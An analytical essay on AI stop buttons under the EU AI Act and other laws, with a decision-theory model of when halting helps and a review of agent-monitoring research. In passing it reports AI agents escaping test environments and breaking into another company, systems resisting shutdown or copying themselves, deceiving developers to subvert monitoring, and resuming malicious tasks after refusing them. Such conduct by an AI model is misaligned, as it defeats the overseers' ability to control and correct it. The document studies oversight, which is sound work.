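# Whether a duty to halt an AI system stays meaningful when overseers cannot judge its outputs

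## What the duty to stop requires and what it leaves to the overseer

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means assigning people to watch an AI system while it runs and giving them the means to correct it, overrule it or switch it off. Several laws now require some version of it. The best known is the EU AI Act, a general law on AI from 2024, which mentions a "stop" button in Article 14(4)(e). Anyone can press a button, but knowing when to press it may take considerable expertise, and the system may do the job better than the person overseeing it could. Whether a stop still protects anyone in that situation depends on what signs of a problem the overseer can recognize without judging the outputs.

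Suppose an electricity company lets an AI system run its regional network, deciding minute by minute how much power each line carries. A shift supervisor has a button that hands the network back to a fixed schedule, and she tested it last week. At two in the morning, the system takes a major line out of service. It may have inferred from several thousand readings that the line was about to overload, or it may have made a mistake that will black out a town by three. She can't redo the calculation, and the engineers who could would need until the afternoon, so she doesn't know whether to press the button.

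The AI Act calls the firm that developed the system and placed it on the market the provider. The electricity company, which uses the system under its own authority, is the deployer. The supervisor is one of the "natural persons" (human beings, not companies) whom the deployer assigns to watch the system and intervene in it, called overseers here. An AI system that acts as a safety component of the electricity supply is high-risk, so the oversight duty applies to it. Other high-risk classes cover uses in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine.

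### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14(1) requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively for as long as they are in use. Under paragraph 2, the purpose of this oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when the system is used as intended and when it is misused in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. The text as it stood on 27 July 2026, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, singles out risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) list those requirements in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, from risk management and data governance to accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. So the overseer is there to deal with failures that these measures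 missed, which are unlikely to be easy to spot.

Paragraph 4 divides the purpose into five abilities, (a) to (e), which the provider must make possible for the overseer "as appropriate and proportionate". They differ considerably in how much they concern the outputs. Ability (a), which covers monitoring, bears most on when to stop, and the reason is easier to see after the other four.

Ability (b) is to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Because this is knowledge about herself, the supervisor can have it without understanding any of the switching decisions, but she can't tell from it which decisions to distrust.

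Ability (c), to interpret the output correctly, does concern the outputs, but interpreting an output requires less than judging it. The supervisor may know exactly what a message such as "line 4 out, overload forecast 90%" means and still have no way to tell whether the forecast is reliable.

Ability (d) is to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This takes no judgement either if the supervisor rejects everything. But to reverse only the bad decisions, the supervisor would need evaluative competence, which is the ability to tell whether a system's output is good or bad by examining it.

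Ability (e) is to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". This does not involve the system's outputs, so a provider can fit the button and an overseer can learn to use it whatever the system does, even if its work is far beyond what the overseer could do.

None of these four requires anyone to be able to check whether an output is right. Whether a provider could satisfy Article 14 with the button alone is a separate legal question. Paragraph 5 does require checking for remote biometric identification, software that identifies people at a distance by their faces or other bodily traits. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement,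 migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats the double check as disproportionate. No such rule applies to any other class of high-risk system or to the supervisor's network.

### Where the Act deals with when to stop

Article 14(4)(e) does not specify when overseers should stop the system. The obvious place to look for such a condition is Article 14(4)(a), which requires that overseers be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". An overseer who can't judge outputs can still notice some of these problems, such as a frozen screen or a system issuing ten times its usual number of commands. Unexpected performance is harder to detect because the overseer must first know what to expect. When a system is useful because it finds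 what its operators would have missed, both its best and its worst decisions may surprise them.

The Act's preamble adds a little through its numbered recitals, which help courts interpret the articles but impose no duties of their own. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, quotes Recital 73, which says the overseer should be able to decide "if, when and how to intervene", or to stop the system "if it does not perform as intended". The recital also calls for mechanisms to guide and inform that decision, so the drafters evidently thought that providers should supply some of the missing knowledge. As a test for stopping, though, "perform as intended" is circular for someone in the supervisor's position. The network system is meant to take out a line that is about to overload, but she cannot establish whether it performed as intended at two in the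 morning.

Article 26(5) is the only one of these provisions that makes stopping compulsory. It requires a deployer to suspend use of a system and inform the provider and the authorities if it has "reason to consider" that using the system according to its instructions may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights (as defined in Article 79(1)).

To meet that threshold, the deployer needs a reason, not proof, and the reason need not come from examining outputs. A warning from the provider, a run of complaints or an accident at another company with the same system could each be enough. This is probably the best textual support for the view that the duty keeps some meaning when nobody on site can judge the outputs. But the duty falls on the company, which may take days to form a view, while the supervisor has an hour. The Act also does not specify what counts as a reason. Perez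 complains more broadly that the Act leaves open who may order a suspension, what evidence it must rest on, and under what conditions the system may start again.

Technical standards could fill that gap. In 2025 Langer and colleagues described the relevant ones as still in development, including a Trustworthiness Framework from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC and an international document, ISO/IEC CD 42105. They expected compliance testing to fall somewhere between a checklist and an experiment. One of their sample checklist items is a stop button with which the overseer can intervene, which an auditor could check in a minute. In an experiment, overseers would work with the system for a set time while testers recorded whether they noticed bad outputs, intervened when they should and overrode the right decisions. That would measure what Article 14(2) is meant to achieve, but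 it is expensive and requires trained staff, and its results may not carry over from one workplace to another. Langer and colleagues add that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could pass as compliant. In October 2026 Perez still found that the Act itself does not specify what evidence a suspension requires. In practice, this leaves the trigger to the provider's instructions for use and any procedure the deployer adds to them.

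### Who builds the stop, who uses it, and from when

The provider has the duty to build the stop. Under Article 14(3), the provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. The provider must also assess these measures in the technical documentation and describe them to the deployer in the instructions for use. Perez criticizes this documentation. It is all done before deployment, and the only technical measures these provisions name are those that help people interpret outputs.

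Using the stop falls to the deployer. Article 26(2) obliges deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and those people control the stop. No public authority may use it. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, can have a dangerous system restricted, withdrawn or recalled, and the Commission can do the same to a general-purpose model, but these powers cover only a product's availability on the market.

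The duties for high-risk systems do not bind anyone yet. They were due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027, but a 2026 amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The National Law Review, reporting the law's entry into force in July 2026, gave the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, credit scoring and the supervisor's electricity network. The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

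### How other instruments set the trigger

Binding rules on stopping AI are rare elsewhere too. Perez reviewed forty AI governance instruments, from statutes in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam to international codes, technical standards and company policies, and found binding stopping requirements in seven. Only three of the seven apply to a system while it is running: the EU AI Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence and Korea's older Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization. The other four, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures and Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, apply instead to a service or to the right to use a system.

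The count somewhat understates how often the law includes a duty to stop. Thirteen of the forty documents are American state statutes on companion chatbots that address the same problem, and counting them as one changes the figure to seven of twenty-eight. About ten others are voluntary documents, which could hardly contain a binding duty. Perez also left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes. These limits don't change the most important finding here, which is that laws providing for a stop usually specify little about the evidence for using it, and the triggers they do include require very different things from the overseer.

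Some duties to stop depend directly on a judgment of the outputs. Under China's 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it. The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary 2023 document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is looser. Its item MANAGE 2.4 calls for mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. This is close to Recital 73, and a supervisor who cannot judge the outputs would have about the same difficulty applying it.

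Other legislators chose harm as the trigger. Under Article 60 of Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can require developers, providers and users to activate an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies", and they must comply unless they have good cause not to. In Vietnam, when a serious incident occurs, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can order its suspension. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing outputs, cut off access to it or shut it down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order such steps after specified kinds of incident.

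People can recognise harm that has already happened without judging the quality of the outputs. But someone has to forecast imminent harm, and an agency head in Seoul is no better placed than the supervisor to say whether a town will lose power at three.

A few texts avoid the problem by tying the stop to a fact that someone can check. California's AI Transparency Act requires a provider to revoke a licence within ninety-six hours if the licensee has modified the system so that it can no longer mark its content as machine-made. The PAUSE Act, a Californian bill that failed in 2026, would have stopped a companion chatbot from replying after a user credibly expressed a crisis twice within seventy-two hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the case. Someone would still have had to decide whether the user's messages were credible expressions of crisis, but no one would have had to assess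 the chatbot's replies.

Some laws also define a warning sign in detail without providing for a halt when it appears. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, to report when a model deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring. The requirement applies only if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. Perez notes that neither statute gives anyone the power to interrupt the model when this happens.

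California may go further. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to maintain the capability for a "full shutdown" and write down in advance the conditions for using it. Two years later, after a summer in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and attacked outside companies, he signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). According to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, the order gave state officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. It did not itself require a kill switch.

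The recommendations appeared two days after that deadline. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the California governor's official announcement, says that companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their own models and that the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone awry. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan gives the fullest account of when the state could intervene, in *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. It reports that the state would step in only if there is a grave danger, such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack, and the developer cannot or will not act. The state's order would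 stay in force while the company challenged it in court. Independent bodies would periodically test the shutdown procedures, partly to make sure that a model could not resist them or copy itself to other servers.

These are proposals, and the legislature does not return until 7 December 2026. They say more than Article 14 does about who acts and in what order, but they are less developed on what evidence would justify acting. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for risk officers on these recommendations and on federal proposals from the same week, points out that all of them assume someone can recognise an imminent catastrophe. Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, find a similar problem with the American bills generally, which leave unclear who can order a shutdown, what it would cover and when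 it would be justified. The Indian Express (2026) described the AI Kill Switch Act as stalled by 20 September, and ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that on 16 September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track another bill, the AI Emergency Button Act.

### The parts of a stop

The supervisor has stop authority, the legal and practical power to interrupt a running AI system, but she lacks evaluative competence, the ability to judge the system's outputs. Phrases such as "kill switch" blur this distinction. A legal right to stop the system would be useless to her without a working button, as would a button her employer had forbidden her to touch. A law can grant stop authority, but evaluative competence depends on the overseer, the task and how far the system's abilities exceed both the overseer's and what the task demands.

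Perez recounts an episode from June 2026 in which the US government used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from two models made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government had enough authority to bring about a halt, but the two sides disagreed about what would justify one. The government pointed to a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm.

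A stop can be divided into a sign, a decision, a halt and a safe state, in that order. A sign is anything an overseer can observe that is more likely when the system is doing harm than when it is not. For the supervisor, one possible sign is the frequency of the current, which a European network holds close to 50 hertz and which drifts when supply and demand are out of balance. Someone has to decide how much drift is too much. This decision sets a trigger, which consists of the sign and the level at which a halt is allowed or required. They may decide in advance, with a written rule like those older safety-critical industries use, or on the spot.

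A good trigger has a high hit rate, which is the share of harmful operations it halts, and a low false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless operations it halts. Suppose the supervisor stops the system whenever the frequency drifts by 0.2 hertz, and over some years this halts 15 of 20 harmful operations and 50 of 1,000 harmless ones. Her hit rate is 75% and her false alarm rate is 5%. If she tightens the rule to 0.1 hertz, both rates will probably rise.

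People can fail to stop a machine even when they see the danger and have the means and authority to act. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at Davis station, near Boston, in which a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders walked past him for more than twenty minutes. Nobody pressed the marked button until a transit employee arrived, though the danger was in plain view and anyone present was entitled to press it, and the man died ten days later.

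A halt interrupts the system and should leave it in a safe state, where neither the system nor anything that depended on it causes further harm. An escalator is more or less safe once it stops. In a chemical plant, an abrupt shutdown can cause the release it was supposed to prevent, so the operators have to shut the process down in sequence. The supervisor's fixed schedule is a safe state only if it can carry that night's load. AI systems that act on their own add another difficulty, because a capable enough system can model the mechanism for stopping it and work against that mechanism. Perez treats this as the main difference between these systems and older machines.

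Of the four parts, the sign depends most directly on the overseer's ability to evaluate, but the quality of the outputs is only one possible sign. In July 2026, for example, a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

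## What a stop is worth to someone who cannot tell good outputs from bad

Hugging Face could stop the July intrusion because it had detected it. The supervisor may have a less clear sign, or none. Her button might then be valuable, useless or harmful, depending on how well her halts match the operations that would have done damage. We can calculate this with decision theory, which compares choices by their average results, and signal detection theory, which separates how well people notice a problem from how readily they report one.

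### The value of stop authority

A single operation, such as the network system's decision to take line 4 out of service, has probability p of being harmful. If it runs, it yields a benefit B if harmless and causes a loss L if harmful. If the supervisor halts it, there is no benefit, and the halt itself causes a loss of C whether or not the operation would have been harmful. What determines C is a large subject of its own, so C is treated here as a given number. If she never stops anything, the average result of an operation is (1 − p)·B − p·L.

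Now suppose she uses the button, with hit rate h and false alarm rate f. Halting a harmful operation replaces a loss of L with a cost of C, so it saves L − C, and this happens with probability p·h. Halting a harmless operation costs her C plus the benefit she would otherwise have had, B + C in all, and this happens with probability (1 − p)·f. Everything she lets run turns out as it would have without her. Compared with never stopping, her stop authority therefore adds this much per operation:

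V = p·h·(L − C) − (1 − p)·f·(B + C)

In the formula, her understanding of the operation matters only through h and f. Someone who can check the switching calculations will probably halt more of the bad operations and fewer of the good ones, but an overseer who can't check them and has a reliable alarm might do just as well.

### Stopping with no information

Suppose the supervisor presses the button on hunches, and her hunches have nothing to do with which operations are harmful. She then halts the same share of both kinds, so h = f. Call that share q, and the formula reduces to

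V = −q·[(1 − p)·B − p·L + C]

The first two terms in the brackets are the system's average result when nobody stops it. If the company had good reason to run the system, that result is positive. C is also positive, so V is negative for any q above zero and falls further as she presses the button more often. Her best policy is never to press it, which makes V zero.

Random halts do some good only if the system loses more than C on an average operation, which could happen if it is more dangerous than the company believes. Halting a third of operations would then be an improvement, but halting all of them would be a bigger one, and never starting the system would be better still.

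So a company can install a working stop button, give someone full authority to use it, and still make matters slightly worse. The EDPS (2025), the office that supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, warned that adding a human to a decision process does not in itself ensure better outcomes. It attributed the usual failures to poor implementation or a lack of control over the system. The case of h = f is different because the supervisor has full control over the system but no basis for deciding when to stop it.

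### How good a sign has to be

If her halts carry some information, h is larger than f. As long as L is larger than C, V is positive when

h / f > (1 − p)·(B + C) / (p·(L − C))

The left side is how many times more likely she is to halt a harmful operation than a harmless one. The right side is the break-even ratio, which is the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss a correct halt prevents, multiplied by the ratio of harmless to harmful operations.

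Suppose, for illustration, that one operation in a hundred is harmful (p = 0.01), a harmless one is worth B = 1, a halt causes a loss of C = 1, and harm causes a loss of L = 100. The right side is then (0.99 × 2) / (0.01 × 99) = 2, so the supervisor has to be more than twice as likely to halt a harmful operation as a harmless one.

| How she stops | h | f | V per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |
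| At random, 30% of the time | 0.30 | 0.30 | about −0.30 |
| On an imperfect sign | 0.60 | 0.05 | about +0.50 |
| Perfectly | 1 | 0 | +0.99 |

The imperfect sign is worth half as much as perfect knowledge. Over 10,000 operations, she halts 60 of the 100 harmful ones and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only about 11% of her halts are warranted, so a manager reading the log might conclude that she is bad at her job. But the 60 correct halts save 99 each, or 5,940, while the 495 false alarms lose 2 each, or 990. Without anyone to halt it, this system loses 0.01 per operation, so it is worth running only because of her halts.

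The same condition works as a rule for a single decision. She should halt when the probability of harm, given everything she has noticed, exceeds (B + C) / (B + L), which is about 2% here. A sign that raises the probability from 1% to a little over 2% is enough, even if she isn't convinced that something is wrong.

Accuracy, the share of operations a supervisor classifies correctly, is a poor way to grade her. In this example, never pressing the button is 99% accurate, while the supervisor with the imperfect sign is about 95% accurate. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a related argument about people who work with AI advice. Two forensic analysts can perform equally well on the usual measures but make different kinds of error, because they require different amounts of evidence before naming a suspect.

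The break-even ratio depends heavily on the stakes. If the loss from a halt is 0.1 instead of 1, the ratio falls to about 1.09, and she needs to do only slightly better than chance. The case for giving stop authority to people who can't judge outputs is therefore strongest when the possible harm is large and halting loses little, because almost any sign is then good enough to act on.

A safer system makes her job harder. If only one operation in 10,000 is harmful and everything else stays the same, the ratio rises to about 202. The sign's value falls from +0.50 to −0.09, because she still halts 5% of the harmless operations and there is little harm left to prevent. So a provider that makes its system safer may turn a useful stop into a nuisance, unless the rarer failures are also much worse.

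### Information from any source

Economists and statisticians would recognise most of this as a problem about the value of information. Someone who decides well can't expect to lose by learning more, because she can always ignore what she learns and act as she would have anyway. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) contains a short proof along these lines. Choosing the best action after seeing the new information must do at least as well on average as any action fixed in advance. The supervisor loses money on her hunches because she acts on them as though they were information.

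The proof is a simple case of a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in the 1950s, beginning with *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). Blackwell uses "experiment" to mean any source of evidence about the state of the world, which here is whether the operation is harmful. One source is a garbling of another if someone could produce it by adding noise to the other's readings, as when a bad connection scrambles some digits of the frequency meter. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out three equivalent conditions. The first is that the worse source is a garbling of the better one. The second is that anyone with the better source can use every strategy available with the worse one. The third is that every decision-maker who updates her beliefs correctly values the better source at least as much, whatever her prior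 beliefs and whatever she stands to lose.

*Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) showed that when there are only two states, harmful and harmless, sources of evidence can be compared by their rates of false alarms and misses alone. So an engineer's check of the output, a frequency meter and a run of phone calls from customers can all be compared on those two rates.

For many pairs of signs, though, which one is better depends on L. Suppose alarm A catches half of the harmful operations with a false alarm rate of 1%, and alarm B catches 90% with a false alarm rate of 20%. B is slightly better when L is 100 (+0.50 against +0.48), but A is much better when L is 50 (+0.23 against +0.05). A regulator who didn't know the stakes therefore couldn't tell which of the two to certify.

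Weak information may also be worth nothing. If the break-even ratio is 2 and the supervisor's only sign is 1.5 times as likely in harmful operations as in harmless ones, she should ignore it, and V is zero. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) cites work on the general conditions under which a first small amount of information adds no value. Two signs of that quality can together justify a halt if they err independently, because seeing both is 2.25 times as likely in a harmful operation as in a harmless one, just above the break-even ratio.

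All of this assumes that nothing reacts to what the supervisor knows. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) shows that learning more beforehand can leave her strictly worse off in games where a second player chooses what to tell her. An AI system that models its own off switch may be such a player.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to human oversight. They argue that oversight works only if people reliably detect errors, by which they mean both inaccurate and unfair outputs. They distinguish two factors that affect detection, sensitivity (how well people can tell errors from correct outputs) and response bias (how inclined people are to report an error given the evidence they perceive).

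Suppose every operation gives the supervisor some amount of evidence of trouble, with harmful operations giving more on average. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Her response bias is the amount of evidence at which she presses. If d′ is zero, harmful and harmless operations look identical to her, and changing that amount raises or lowers h and f together, as with the hunches. If the evidence follows the usual bell curves, the sign in the table (h = 0.6, f = 0.05) corresponds to a d′ of about 1.9.

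A company that tells its supervisor to be more cautious changes her response bias but not her sensitivity. Under the frequency rule, she halted at a drift of 0.2 hertz, which caught 75% of harmful operations with a false alarm rate of 5%. Suppose that halting at 0.1 hertz catches 90% of harmful operations but also stops 25% of harmless ones. At the stakes in the worked example, V falls from 0.64 to 0.40. The tighter rule prevents more harm but is still worse overall, because it halts an additional 15% of harmful operations and an additional 20% of harmless ones. That is a ratio of 0.75, and she needed at least 2.

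The same ratio sets the best threshold. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses the standard formula, which calculates the threshold from the probability of a signal and the payoff of each outcome. With the payoffs used here, she should press once the evidence is twice as likely to come from a harmful operation as from a harmless one. If a second alarm has already sounded, p is higher and she should press on weaker evidence. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for people who work alongside an automated classifier, who do best with one threshold for when the classifier has raised an alert and another for when it hasn't.

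Raising sensitivity takes more work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also describes monitoring as signal detection and lists what it requires: overseers must receive the relevant cues in time, notice them, and interpret them correctly. A log that arrives an hour late fails the first requirement, however skilled its reader. V is a crude version of the paper's test for oversight, which is how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, including harm from mistaken interventions.

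An experiment with AI overseers shows how far response bias can shift while detection stays the same. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models review restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. Each recommendation was either correct or broke exactly one of the user's criteria, and the evidence of the violation was always visible. The researchers varied how much detail the recommender gave about its own checks, and whether labels showed which restaurant each piece of evidence described. Across the five models, the hit rate rose from 99.3% with no account of the checks to 100% with the most detailed one, but in the most susceptible model the false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%. The labels reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, and two models from Anthropic barely changed.

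At the stakes in the worked example, an overseer with a perfect hit rate and a false alarm rate of 58% would have a V of −0.16. With a false alarm rate of 96%, V would be −0.91, nearly as bad as halting everything. Both results are worse than having no overseer, even though the overseer catches every error. The supervisor's situation is harder than the one in the experiment because her screen doesn't show her proof that a bad switching decision is wrong.

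### Stops that come late

So far a halt has prevented the whole loss. If half the town is already dark when the supervisor presses, she can save only the other half. Let s be the share of L that a halt can still prevent. A hit then saves s·L − C, and the formula becomes

V = p·h·(s·L − C) − (1 − p)·f·(B + C)

With the sign from the table, V drops from 0.50 to about 0.20 when s is one half, and to 0.02 when s is one fifth. V turns negative when s falls below about 17.5%, and the same supervisor, with the same sign and skill, would then do better not to press the button.

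Waiting allows more evidence to accumulate. Suppose that by half past two the hit rate would be 90% and the false alarm rate 2%, but half of the loss would already have happened. V would be about 0.40, less than the 0.50 from acting on the poorer sign at two. Engineers who could settle the question by the afternoon would have nearly perfect discrimination, but they could prevent almost none of the loss. For fast harms, an overseer who can't judge outputs but has a prompt sign may therefore be more useful than an expert who needs time. For slower harms, such as a hiring system that gradually disadvantages some group of applicants, the expert is probably more useful.

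### What the overseer does not know

The formula requires numbers that the supervisor may not have. If she can't tell good operations from bad ones, she may not know that one in a hundred is harmful.

She doesn't need to know it very precisely. With h = 0.6 and f = 0.05, V is positive for any p above about 0.17%, or one operation in 600, if the other numbers hold. With p at 1%, it is positive for any L above 17.5. She could overestimate either p or L by a factor of more than five and still be right to use the sign. A sign that barely clears the ratio would not leave her this much room for error.

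A harder problem is that people may disagree about which operations count as harmful. A blackout is clearly harmful, but Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out that detecting unfairness requires first choosing a standard of fairness. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, imagine a provider of hiring software that specifies minimum selection rates for minority groups, and they ask whether the deployer's overseer would be bound by that view of fairness. If she isn't, the same halt may be a hit by her standard and a false alarm by the provider's. Then h and f have no single value, and neither does V.

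The costs may also fall on different people. If the electricity company would bear only a tenth of the loss from a blackout, L is 10 for the company and the ratio it needs is 22. The sign worth +0.50 to everyone combined is then worth about −0.05 to the company. The company would have a financial reason to discourage halts that benefit the town, which is an argument for imposing the duty by law.

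False alarms may make the supervisor less willing to press stop. The imperfect sign gives her about eight unwarranted halts for every warranted one. The evidence in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* concerns trust in automated warnings, which is not quite the same as willingness to press stop. Both false alarms and misses reduce that trust, but false alarms typically reduce it less. If she began ignoring a random half of the signs, h and f would both halve. Their ratio would stay at 12 and V would drop to about 0.25, so this kind of fatigue would make the stop less valuable but not harmful.

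She will have most trouble finding out whether the sign works at all. Nothing bad follows when she halts an operation, so she can't tell whether she prevented a blackout or interrupted a sound decision. Suppose the log for 10,000 operations shows 555 halts and 40 accidents that she failed to prevent. That log would look the same whether 60 of the halts prevented harm or only 10 did, but V would be 0.50, as before, in the first case and −0.01 in the second. V is zero if about 11 of the halts prevented harm.

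Testers can get around this by planting faults and counting how many the overseer stops. Langer and colleagues described roughly this kind of experiment in their paper on compliance testing. The testers know which operations are bad because they made them bad, but they can't know whether the failures of a system more capable than they are will resemble the ones they thought to plant.

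## Signs of trouble that can be read without judging the output

The supervisor can't check the calculation behind the decision to take line 4 out of service, but she can check whether the system had permission to switch that line, whether it often switches lines at two in the morning, and whether anyone has reported a power cut. Someone in her position can look for six kinds of sign: a breach of the system's permissions, a departure from its usual behaviour, visible harm or complaints, wrong answers on test cases, bad outcomes that arrive later, and disagreement with an independent system or expert. Several of these still depend on expertise, but an expert can supply it in advance by drawing up the permissions or solving the test cases, so the overseer only has to read the result.

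### Breaches of permission or scope

AI agents carry out tasks by using tools such as e-mail, databases and program code. Operators normally limit what the agents may open, change or contact, and software logs what they do. An overseer can find a breach by comparing the log with the limits. If the network system is limited to one region and sends a command to a substation in the neighbouring region, the supervisor can identify the breach without knowing whether the command was a good one. Setting the limits takes expertise, and careless limits cause false alarms when they leave out things the system legitimately needs.

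This sign reveals intrusions, unauthorised spending and messages to people the system had no legitimate reason to contact. It does not reveal any harm the system does within its permissions, such as the decision about line 4, because switching lines is the system's job.

Sometimes an agent states a limit and then crosses it. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that explicitly refused a malicious request and later began carrying it out, often starting with harmless-looking steps such as inspecting files. The paper attributes this to the refusal being only text, which the software did not treat as the end of the task, so the agent kept planning. An overseer without technical training could spot a refusal followed by further commands, but only when the agent had recognised the danger.

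Permitted steps can also add up to something harmful. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential file, write a summary and send e-mail, and still leak the file by doing all three in a row. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) presents a monitor for such sequences. The monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has opened, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve fixed rules assign each combination one of five risk levels, the highest of which is a violation. For example, opening sensitive data and then using the network irreversibly is a violation.

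Dhodapkar and Pishori used past runs to estimate how often agents move from each risk level to every other level in a single step. These estimates are enough to calculate the chance that a run at a given level will reach a violation within, say, five steps. The method is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. The chance was 85% from even a mild risk level in tasks that involved communicating with outsiders, but below 5% from any level in technical tasks. The monitor therefore uses separate estimates for each type of task and raises an alarm when the chance passes a threshold.

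The researchers collected 357 runs of the language model Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and technical tasks and kept 72 runs for testing. The monitor flagged 36 of the 38 test runs that ended in a violation, on average 3.7 steps before it occurred, and 4 of the 34 that did not. They compared the monitor with a keyword filter and with a second language model that judged each action. The last column below gives the value of halting on each alarm, using the stakes from the earlier worked example, where the overseer needed a ratio of hits to false alarms above 2.

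| Monitor | Hit rate | False alarm rate | h / f | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 44.7% | 55.9% | 0.8 | −0.66 |
| AI judge, one action at a time | 52.6% | 38.2% | 1.4 | −0.24 |
| AI judge, shown the three latest actions | 57.9% | 47.1% | 1.2 | −0.36 |
| Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor | 94.7% | 11.8% | 8.0 | +0.70 |

Only the last of these would have been worth acting on. The test was small, but even at the pessimistic ends of the 95% confidence intervals, the hit rate (83%) would be about three times the false-alarm rate (27%).

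The result is less impressive when the runs are split by type of task. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in a violation, but only 6 of the 157 system administration and debugging runs did. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task, without watching the agent, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 other runs (12%), nearly the same as the monitor. The monitor may still be better at showing when a violation is close, but the test gives little reason to think that it separates runs with violations from those without within a type of task.

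The test is also somewhat circular because the monitor tracks the same variables that define a violation. The monitor can't read e-mails, so a message would count as a violation even if the agent had removed every private detail, while a message full of false but public information would not. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate in communication tasks. It may also unfairly penalize the AI judge for correctly letting a cleaned-up message through.

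The average run was only about eight steps long, and an agent may take a step every few seconds, so a warning 3.7 steps ahead helps a human overseer only if the software pauses the run while she looks at it.

### Departures from usual behaviour

The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) distinguishes detecting an anomaly (a departure from normal or expected behaviour) from locating or explaining the fault behind it. An overseer who can't judge a system's outputs can still detect anomalies. If the network system normally issues four switching commands an hour but tonight is issuing forty, the supervisor can see that something has changed without knowing why.

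Normal behaviour does not have to be defined by hand. *AgentTether* (2026) describes a detector that learns it from logs without any examples labelled as failures. The detector hides log entries, such as which tool the agent used or whether a step succeeded, and learns to fill them in from the surrounding steps. Steps that fit the learned pattern badly get a high anomaly score. The scoring happens after the run ends, so it helps with diagnosis and with the next run, but it cannot warn anyone during the run.

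*TrajAD* (2026) proposes checking the agent periodically while it works, so it can go back to the step where it went wrong. *TrajAD* also notes a shortage of datasets that contrast normal runs with anomalous ones. Without such datasets, it is hard to know how good any of these detectors is.

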